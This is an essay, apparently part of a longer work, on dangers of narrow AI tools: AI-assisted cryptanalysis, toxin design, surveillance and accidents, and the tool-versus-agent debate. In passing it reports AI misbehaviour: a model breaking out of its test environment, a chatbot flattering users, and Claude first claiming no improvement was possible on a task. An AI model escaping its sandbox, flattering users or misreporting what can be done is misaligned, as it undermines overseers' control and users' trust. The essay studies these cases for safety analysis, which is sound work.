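An AI tool can cause harm when people misuse it, when they have an accident because they trusted a wrong output, or when the tool pursues aims of its own. The worry about unfriendly AI was mostly about the AI's own aims, and narrowness mainly reduces that danger. A program limited to chemistry cannot plan to seize power, but somebody can still use it to look for a poison.

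### Why fast satisfiability would break encryption

AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles messages with a secret key at least 128 bits long. An attacker often has the scrambled message and knows part of the original, such as the standard opening of a web page request. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys at 10¹⁸ a second would take about ten trillion years.

The attacker could instead turn the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, because a cipher is a long series of simple operations on bits. One of these, XOR, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so if a message bit of 1 combined with an unknown key bit gives 0, the key bit must be 1. A real cipher mixes each key bit with many others, so nobody can work out the key one bit at a time. But the attacker can make every intermediate bit a variable, write a few conditions for each operation, and add the known message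 and its scrambled form. Any solution to these conditions includes a key that turns the message into that scrambled form. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes test problems for SAT solvers that researchers built in much the same way.

If the conditions for an AES key took a million symbols to write, asr's quartic-time method, running at 10¹⁸ steps a second, would find the key in about twelve days.

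Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, would also fail. In RSA, an older public-key method, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplication is also a series of operations on bits, so a solver could find the primes. Switching to another public-key method would not help, because a computer can always quickly check whether a private key matches a public one.

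Some encryption would remain secure. A one-time pad encrypts each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. A scrambled ten-letter word could be any ten-letter word, and no solver could determine which. But people would have to deliver enough key in advance to cover everything they wanted to send.

A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily cause any of this. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems. If the best method's running time grew with the hundredth power of the input's length, an input of a million symbols would take 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

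A strong enough theorem prover would be as useful to an attacker as a fast SAT solver. The key itself is a short proof that some key turns a given message into a given encrypted text. Even Yudkowsky's provability oracle could reveal a 128-bit AES key with one question per bit. The oracle's design limits what an AI with bad goals can do, but it doesn't protect against misuse by the person asking the questions.

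### What solvers and language models have broken

Existing SAT solvers are far less powerful than this. The hash function SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint of a file in 64 steps. Its security depends on nobody finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. With a suitable collision, a forger could get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a different one.

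In *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) found that an ordinary solver could produce collisions for at most 28 of SHA-256's 64 steps. Adding a computer algebra system to detect contradictions raised this to 38, but only in an easier version of the problem that let them choose the function's starting value. A specialised search tool had already reached 38 steps in 2013. The difficulty grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps, so 38 is much further from 64 than it sounds.

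General language models have had more success. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review at NIST, the American standards agency. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For a small version called HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

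Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and nobody was using the scheme yet. But restoring the lost security would have required its designers to double its key size, which would have removed much of its advantage over rival schemes. The designers later withdrew HAWK, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the attack as a more thorough use of tools that cryptographers already had.

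The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still not a practical threat, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models on 191 cryptographic schemes, 49 of which already had known practical attacks. The least successful model, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of those 49, and the most successful, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. Of the other 142 schemes, the models broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Two models independently found what seems to be a new attack that recovers the whole 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so no company can withdraw it.

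On November 30, 2026, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards meant to resist such computers. A panel of independent cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

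Anthropic still said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, which both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. If someone broke the mathematics of ML-KEM, Microsoft's proof that its code matches the standard would still be valid, but the code would no longer keep anything secret.

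So far this work has probably made cryptography safer, because HAWK's weakness was found before anyone depended on it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the panel, argues that using AI to look for such flaws "is a must", since it is better to find them before adversaries do. Governments are replacing their encryption anyway. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that American agencies must move their most important systems to new key-exchange methods by the end of 2030 and to new signatures by the end of 2031.

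A flaw in a cryptographic scheme would do much more harm if the scheme were already in use. About 70 percent of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, though usually together with an older method, so an attacker with today's computers would have to break both. Switching to new encryption would not protect messages that an attacker had already copied. Computers also use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker, so anyone who could forge them might take over a very large number of machines at once.

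### Poisons, proteins and viruses

A narrow tool can suggest chemical weapons, and people can't replace a vulnerable nervous system as they can a weak cipher. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set their drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The model could do this even though its abilities were narrow and it had no goals outside its task.

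However, these were only predictions, and the team did not make any of the molecules. Most poisoners also don't need a new formula. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, which chemists had known about since the 1930s. The experiment is good evidence that a tool built for medicine can be used to look for poisons, but it does little to show that such tools have made a massacre much more likely.

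Biological tools could be more dangerous, because a virus can spread. In March 2025 the American National Academies concluded that AI tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins, but that none could design an entirely new virus. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They based the designs on a well-known natural virus and excluded viruses that infect people from the model's training data. Narrowing the model in this way reduced the danger of misuse, though someone with a copy of a model may be able to train it further.

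The main safeguard is screening by companies that make DNA to order, many of which check orders against known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins in ways that some screening software missed. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the upgraded tools caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Nobody had made the redesigned proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been toxic. Screening also can't stop a customer who buys from a company that doesn't use it.

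### Surveillance by a limited system

The surveillance example in the 2011 discussion was about Syria, where mass protests had begun three months earlier. The commenter started with an AI of limited abilities but then imagined giving the Syrian government an "AGI", or general AI. The limited AI is enough for the argument, because recognising faces and flying drones are both narrow tasks.

The reply was that the protesters would have the same technology and could use it to keep their protests at a level where the government couldn't be sure its troops would obey an order to shoot. The respondent added that better weapons, communications and record-keeping had not clearly favoured either freedom or tyranny.

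East Germany fits this reply quite well. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million. But the security forces held back when some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government lost power even though it had plenty of information about its opponents.

Opposing sides may not have equal tools. Face-recognition software mostly helps whoever owns the cameras and the national file of photographs. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a system that combines data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to flag people for investigation, and the people it flags have nothing comparable. Software also reduces the need for guards, some of whom may sympathise with protesters. If one guard can watch 20 screens, monitoring a million cameras without software would take 150,000 guards working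 in three shifts.

Armed drones could matter even more than cameras. If the main limit on dictators is that soldiers might refuse to shoot, drones controlled by a few loyal officers would remove that limit. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that cameras alone would save a dictator, but also a reason to fear narrow military AI.

### Accidents without a bad user

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Historians disagree about how close this came to nuclear war. The system did only one job and had no aims, so it was dangerous only because people might believe its false reports.

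Translators can cause accidents in the same way. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

The most likely accident with a prover is that people misunderstand what a theorem states and rely on it anyway. Anthropic released Lean proofs with its lattice papers, but at that time only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. If a government chose a cipher because of such a theorem, a mistake in the statement could expose decades of messages. Proofs written by people can also be wrong. KINDI, a proposed encryption scheme, had a published security proof, and Claude Mythos 5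 found an attack that exposed an error in the proof.

Careful checking would prevent many of these accidents, but it is slow. Claude took a week to find its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. As AI produces more results, people will be more tempted to use them unchecked.

### Aims of the tool, and of whoever uses it

A narrow prover is very unlikely to have dangerous aims of its own. AlphaProof learned about code and mathematics and can only propose proof steps, while an ordinary SAT solver has learned nothing about the world. A translator built from a language model has learned far more about people, so its safety depends more on whether anyone connects it to other tools.

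The systems that found the new cryptographic attacks were general models working on a narrow task. In the AES experiment, Claude at first maintained that no improvement was possible, and later tried to switch to a different cipher. A researcher had to tell it to continue. This behavior was harmless and is not evidence of hidden goals, but it shows that giving a general model a narrow task does not make it behave like a narrow tool.

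A general AI with bad goals could misuse narrow tools, just as a person could. A fast SAT solver would let it forge software updates, and a biological design tool might help it make a pathogen. An AI far more capable than people could perhaps build such tools itself, so ready-made ones would matter most to an AI only somewhat more capable than people. Some protections against human misuse would also work against an AI. A company that screens every DNA order can refuse a dangerous one whether a person or an AI placed it.

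## Does work on narrow tools bring general AI closer?

A narrow tool can be harmless in use and still add to the danger if the methods behind it help somebody build a general AI. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a method that works well on one task often works on others. Money spent on a better translator or prover may therefore also pay for part of a general AI. If general AI then arrives before people know how to make it safe, the tool may have done more harm than good.

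The strength of this argument depends on how much general AI has taken from narrow tools and how soon its developers would have found the same methods anyway. Machine translation is the clearest example, because researchers working on translation invented the network design behind today's language models.

### The Transformer came from translation

Most translation networks of the mid-2010s were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word. This made training slow, because the network could not process the fiftieth word until it had finished the forty-ninth. Reading this way also made it hard to connect words that were far apart.

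Translation researchers eased the second problem with attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any word in the sentence. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Luong, Pham and Manning reported that attention improved their English–German system by 5 points of BLEU. BLEU is an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

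Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part and kept the attention. They called the result the Transformer. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Take the word "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The network compares the query for "it" with the key for every word in the sentence, which gives each word a score:

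score = (query · key) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and d is the length of the lists. The network then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to 1. The new representation of "it" is the average of all the words' values, using these weights.

Suppose "trophy" scores 3, "suitcase" scores 1, and the other words score too low to matter. The weights are then e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 percent, for "trophy" and 12 percent for "suitcase". The network now represents "it" mostly as the trophy, which allows it to choose the right French pronoun. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody programs these connections. The full Transformer runs eight such comparisons side by side in each of its layers. Vaswani and colleagues found two that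 seemed to specialise in linking pronouns to what they referred to.

They tested the design on two standard translation tasks. For English to German, it trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs and scored 28.4, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system. For English to French, the paper gives two scores, 41.0 and 41.8, which are close to the best earlier system's 41.3, but that system needed about 50 times as much computation.

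Nothing in this design is specific to translation. It relates each item in a series to all the others and processes every item at once, which suits the chips companies use for AI. Vaswani and colleagues also tried it on parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With little adjustment, the design scored 92.7 out of 100, close to the 93.3 of the best specialised parser. They planned to try images, audio and video next.

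Turning the Transformer into a language model took only a small change. One half of the original network read the foreign sentence, and the other half wrote the translation by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Removing the first half and training the second on ordinary text produces a language model. OpenAI did this in 2018 with the first GPT, which it trained on several thousand unpublished books. Ordinary text is much more plentiful than translated sentence pairs, so the new models could learn from far more data and about many more subjects.

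### Would it have happened anyway?

So work on a narrow tool helped to produce general AI, but it is less clear how much sooner general AI arrived as a result. Vaswani and colleagues were already thinking beyond translation, and their paper's introduction names language modelling as another use for networks of this kind. Other groups were also trying to replace recurrent networks with something faster. Facebook's translation system, for example, used convolution, a technique from image recognition.

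Recurrent networks, the older design, had not reached their limit either. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually every system in the 2018 news translation competition used the Transformer. But several of the Transformer's inventors then showed that recurrent networks could do even better at translation if engineers borrowed some of its other features. Recurrent networks would still have been slower to train on huge amounts of text, and that speed mattered most for language models. Somebody would probably have found a design similar to the Transformer within a few years, though nobody can measure the delay.

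The Transformer was also an unusually influential invention. Thousands of other papers on translation dealt with rare words, small languages or ways to score translations, and most of them probably did little for general AI. Funding a typical translation project was therefore much less risky than this example suggests, but a funder in 2016 could not have known which project would advance general AI.

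### Proofs and answers as training signals

A language model that only imitates text has trouble becoming much better than the people who wrote it. Developers can get past this limit by giving the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding correct attempts. AlphaProof learns this way, with Lean's kernel checking its proofs, and companies now use similar rewards to train general models to reason.

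In the Chinese company DeepSeek's method, for example, the model attempts the same problem many times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below it. The program rescales these differences and uses them to train the model to write text more like the correct attempts and less like the wrong ones.

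This method passed from narrow mathematical tools into a general system. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 for DeepSeekMath, a model specialised in mathematics. In August the company used it to train a Lean prover, which earned 1 point if Lean accepted a proof and 0 if not. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model trained with the same method. An experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone improved from about 16 percent to 71 percent on an American mathematics contest.

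Formal proof seems to have contributed less. DeepSeek described rewarding R1 for correct final answers in mathematics and for programs that passed tests, neither of which requires Lean. The company also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaProof uses, but abandoned it, partly because ordinary text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. The idea of rewarding checkable answers also had origins outside theorem proving. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer.

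OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad also suggests a separate route. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on the result, as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the model used no tools and that Wei stressed how hard its ordinary-language proofs are to verify. A method that needed a proof checker would therefore not have been enough. But this is OpenAI's own description of an unpublished method, and outsiders cannot tell how much the method owed to earlier work on provers.

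Lean could become more important as a training signal because it checks every step of a proof, whereas checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess. A model can also practise on an unlimited number of formal statements. A large collection of formal problems built to train a narrow prover also makes it easier to train a general model.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

Narrow tools can also speed up general AI by making it cheaper to build. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores them, and the system stores the best correct versions in a database as starting points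 for further changes. The system also keeps the database varied so that the search isn't limited to small variations of one idea.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of the basic calculations in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a better Gemini could make AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings.

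A year later Google was using it much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and one of its circuit designs had gone directly into them. It also took two days to find better rules for managing fast-access memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to train one of its largest Transformer models twice as fast. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google DeepMind gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so it is unclear whether the total saving is still small.

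AlphaEvolve is a weak example of a narrow tool, because a general model generates all of its proposals. AlphaChip, another Google system, is a better example, because it learned only to arrange components on a chip. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI training chips, though critics dispute whether these layouts are better than those from ordinary design software.

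The same kind of tool can also help with safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes. These are small programs that read a model's internal activity, for example to detect misuse. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs from one simple starting program. The researchers still had to work out why designs that did well on the score it was optimising did less well on separate tests. An optimiser improves whatever its evaluator measures, and so far training speed is much easier to measure than safety.

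### A machine that needs a theorem prover

In one design for a self-improving AI, a theorem prover determines when the system may change itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, surroundings and utility function, a formula for how well it is doing.

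The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than keeping the current code. The machine switches as soon as the searcher finds such a pair. The new code can replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code in place, it keeps searching, so it should not accept a small improvement that prevents a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. One change would raise the rate to 11 but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 11,000 points. If the axioms imply that the machine would otherwise find a change that raises the rate to 20 after another 100 hours, waiting would earn 100 × 10 + 900 × 20, or 19,000 points. The machine then cannot prove that the first change is better, so it rejects it.

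The Singularity Institute wanted proofs that an AI's goals would survive a million changes to its code. A strong prover might therefore make self-improvement safer, but it would also enable a Gödel machine to improve itself. The machine's proofs guarantee only that a change serves the utility function it already has. If that function is slightly wrong, a better prover would help the machine pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

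However, the machine lacks much more than a prover. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful with the axioms, time and memory it has. Nobody has written axioms that describe the real world well enough, and nobody can prove that a change to a network with billions of weights will make it more useful.

Engineers who want AI to improve AI now mostly use tests instead of proofs, as AlphaEvolve does. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tasks. Its score on one standard test rose from 20 to 50 percent, although its underlying language model stayed the same. If testing continues to work this well, better provers will do little to bring on an intelligence explosion.

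### Is a good prover almost a general AI?

All these arguments treat the prover and the general AI as separate things. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stronger claim in 2021. He wrote that good versions of theorem proving and programming are "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already", and explicitly excluded bad versions. The preface to the published transcript of an online discussion with Yudkowsky quotes the passage. If Soares was right, anyone who funds a really good prover is funding general AI directly.

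Yudkowsky gave a reason for expecting this in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that September. He argued that humans prove theorems with abilities that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with other people, so an AI that learned to prove theorems well might also become good at those things. He compared this to driving. A system that is very good at driving red cars will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common.

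Ngo thought that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. He also pointed out that evolution and AI training are very different, because humans had to survive in a dangerous environment and a prover only has to prove theorems.

Yudkowsky allowed for an exception, in which a "shallow" system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of simple patterns through self-play and searching very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

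AlphaProof resembles this exception. It reached the level of an Olympiad silver medallist by training on a huge number of problems and searching deeply, and the network that finds its proofs can do nothing else. So mathematics at that level doesn't require anything close to general AI. This is evidence against Soares's claim if that level counts as good theorem proving. He could reasonably reply that it doesn't, because research mathematics is much harder than a contest for school students.

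The research-level results of 2026 fit the claim better. Claude, which helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, can also write software and find flaws in ciphers. But Anthropic trained it on a broad range of material, so its other abilities may not have come from learning mathematics. General models are also among the best translators, and few people would conclude that translation is almost general AI. A better test would be a prover that could do original research after being trained only on mathematics. If it were also good at planning and persuasion, Yudkowsky's argument would look much stronger.

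Yudkowsky was more clearly right about the speed of progress. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) recorded their disagreement about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Models from Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and a comment on the post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

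Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. But he also thought the bet had little to do with "deep facts about intelligence", because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A narrow prover could have won the bet for Yudkowsky just as well as a general model.

### Choosing what to speed up

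In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people should try to slow down technologies that increase the risk of human extinction and speed up those that reduce it. He called this principle differential technological development. On this view, narrow tools that bring general AI closer can still be worth developing if they bring protection closer by a larger or more important amount.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to AI. It recommends speeding up tools for forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification, computer security and safety research. Forethought does not expect anybody to bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. But even a few months could matter if a protective ability then arrives before the dangerous one it guards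 against. For example, a tool that had repaired PHP before AI could find exploitable flaws in it would have prevented the attacks of October 2026, but the same tool arriving a month later would have been much less useful.

Forethought also thinks speeding up good tools is easier than slowing down bad ones. A group can build a tool without anyone's permission, but if a developer gives up a profitable project, another can take it over.

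Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that tools far from the centre of AI research, such as software for automated negotiation, probably have very little net effect on when general AI arrives. This is because they might attract more investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from more general work. Tools that automate research are more likely to speed up AI in general. For these, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of having more time to prepare.

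Here is a simple version of that comparison, with invented numbers. Suppose a grant would make a protective tool ready six months earlier, and the tool has a 10 percent chance of being needed during those months. If it is needed, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, so the expected benefit is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 points. Suppose also that each extra week of preparation before general AI arrives reduces the risk by 0.05 points. The grant is worthwhile if it brings general AI forward by less than 0.3 / 0.05, or six weeks. The table assumes the same benefit for three projects.

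| Project | General AI arrives earlier by | Benefit (points) | Cost (points) | Net reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified cryptographic library | 0 weeks | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Narrow prover using known methods | 1 week | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Prover based on a new training method | 9 weeks | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The result depends heavily on how much a week of extra time is worth, and people disagree about that. Someone might think extra time is worth almost nothing because safety researchers can't do much until they have more capable models to study. In that case, even the new training method would be worth funding. But if a week were worth 0.5 points, the narrow prover would increase the risk too.

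Work on most narrow tools probably also affects the timing of general AI less now than it did in 2017. Many of the strongest provers and translators start from general models, so their makers mostly use methods that general AI developers already have. The disadvantage for funders is that the next general model may soon replace the tool they paid for. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete.

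Funders can reduce the risk further by choosing what kind of work to support. Writing specifications, checking definitions and improving proof checkers all make proofs more useful without teaching a general model much. New training methods are riskier. Specialised datasets and automatic ways to score a task, both of which Forethought recommends, are also riskier because developers of general AI can use them for training.

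Secrecy might help as well. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that AI laboratories should let researchers keep discoveries unpublished without harming their careers, since each published advance leaves less time before somebody builds a dangerous system. For most tools, secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to trust the results. A prover is an exception, because its makers could keep the training method secret and still publish every proof for anybody to check.

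## Would narrow tools meet the demand for general AI?

The debate about whether safer tools could replace general AI goes back to a 2012 proposal for "tool AI". In that debate, a tool is an AI that gives advice and never acts, but its abilities may be very broad. A narrow tool does only one task, but may act as an agent within it. Removing agency or breadth might make an AI safer, but people would pay for both of these features.

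### An AI that only gives advice

In May 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained the decision in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought even if the institute built an AI it believed to be friendly, the result would be disastrous more than 90 percent of the time. He also complained that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.

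Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He said a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it and explains the likely results. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool instead of an agent. Nothing in such a program is aimed at getting the action done, so deceiving people would serve no purpose. He expected general AI to work like this by default, since nearly all existing software could.

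Yudkowsky replied the next month that displaying the results is much harder than it sounds. Deep Blue picks a move by searching billions of positions, and nobody can read through that search. A more powerful planner would have to choose what to tell people, so its makers would need to define a good explanation. Suppose they reward the AI for predictions that come true. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that he will certainly die soon. The answer leads him to kill himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the makers instead reward good outcomes, the AI may say false things that lead people to act well.

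He also doubted that software gives advice by default. People mostly notice the software that gives them information, but a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

Both men were partly right about what followed. The first widely used general AI systems were chatbots that did little besides answer questions, which is close to what Karnofsky expected. But defining a good answer also proved to be a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed.

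### Why tools turn into agents

*Tools want to become agents* points out that when people ask a tool for the best plan, that plan can use the tool itself as a resource. If the tool is the most capable planner available, the best plan may be to stop using it only as an adviser and let it run the project. The tool's owner can refuse, but would have to accept a worse plan.

The writer Gwern develops the economic side of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually rather have a car that drives itself. People who check an AI's decisions also slow it down. If a person takes up a share h of the time a job needs, and the AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

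1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person's part of a job takes 10 percent of the time and an AI does the rest 100 times faster, the whole job becomes about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make it only 10 times faster. The AI's owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

The person using a tool may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the engines suggested moves and people picked among them. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

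Some jobs may keep their human supervisors. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change. A second's delay ruins a high-frequency trading business, but a hospital can wait ten minutes for a doctor to approve a treatment, and its patients may insist on that approval.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 100 °C, and we want to find its melting point to within 0.1 °C by testing whether it has melted at one temperature at a time. Testing evenly spaced temperatures takes about 1,000 experiments, but a system that chooses each temperature after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs only 10. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman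 only after playing against itself.

But this kind of choice need not give an AI any power over the world. A person could carry out the ten experiments and would hardly slow the project down. AlphaGo only chose where to place stones on a board. Many of Gwern's other examples are about which data a network trains on or how long it spends on a question. They are good evidence that strong AI will make choices during its training and calculations, but only weak evidence that it must be able to do things like spend money. The economic argument is a better reason to expect agents that act in the world.

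Companies have behaved as that argument predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. It also argues that training on harder problems makes models more persistent, whether or not anyone intends this. In one of its examples, a security test given to OpenAI's o1 model was broken, and the model got out of its test environment and fixed the problem itself.

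Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer to the institute, but in giving it Karnofsky conceded that having a safe tool would not be enough.

### Many services instead of one agent

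Drexler proposed to keep the breadth of general AI without building a general agent. In his theory, people would have a large collection of AI services, each for a bounded task, including one for developing new services. If somebody needed an ability that no existing system had, this service would help engineers design, train and test a new component. The collection could then do anything a general AI could do, so he concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value".

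Self-driving cars show how this might work. Each car collects experience but does not change its own software. The company combines the experience of the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and tests it before release. The system that learns is therefore separate from the systems that drive, and a thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one.

Drexler also thinks specialised components can improve a broad system. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving would see few examples. A separate model of human behaviour could learn how children chase balls from playgrounds, and engineers could use it in many other products. Independent services can also check each other's outputs.

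Richard Ngo replied to Drexler's theory of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He agreed that specialised services would probably replace people in many jobs before anyone built a superhuman general AI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent.

One reason narrow tools might not meet the demand for general AI is that many tasks are hard to divide among separate tools. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his reply. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Different tasks also use the same abilities, such as understanding language and planning, so it may be cheaper to put those abilities in one system.

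Something must also coordinate the services. Ngo imagined a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the two services become one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps to maximise the value of the company's shares. A service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan is easy to connect to another that carries out the next step. Each service has a bounded job, but the plan can be dangerous even if the planner stops running once the plan is written.

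Drexler recognised much of this. He warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expected people to build general agents anyway unless somebody actively prevented them. He argued that by then, other AI services could help keep those agents under control.

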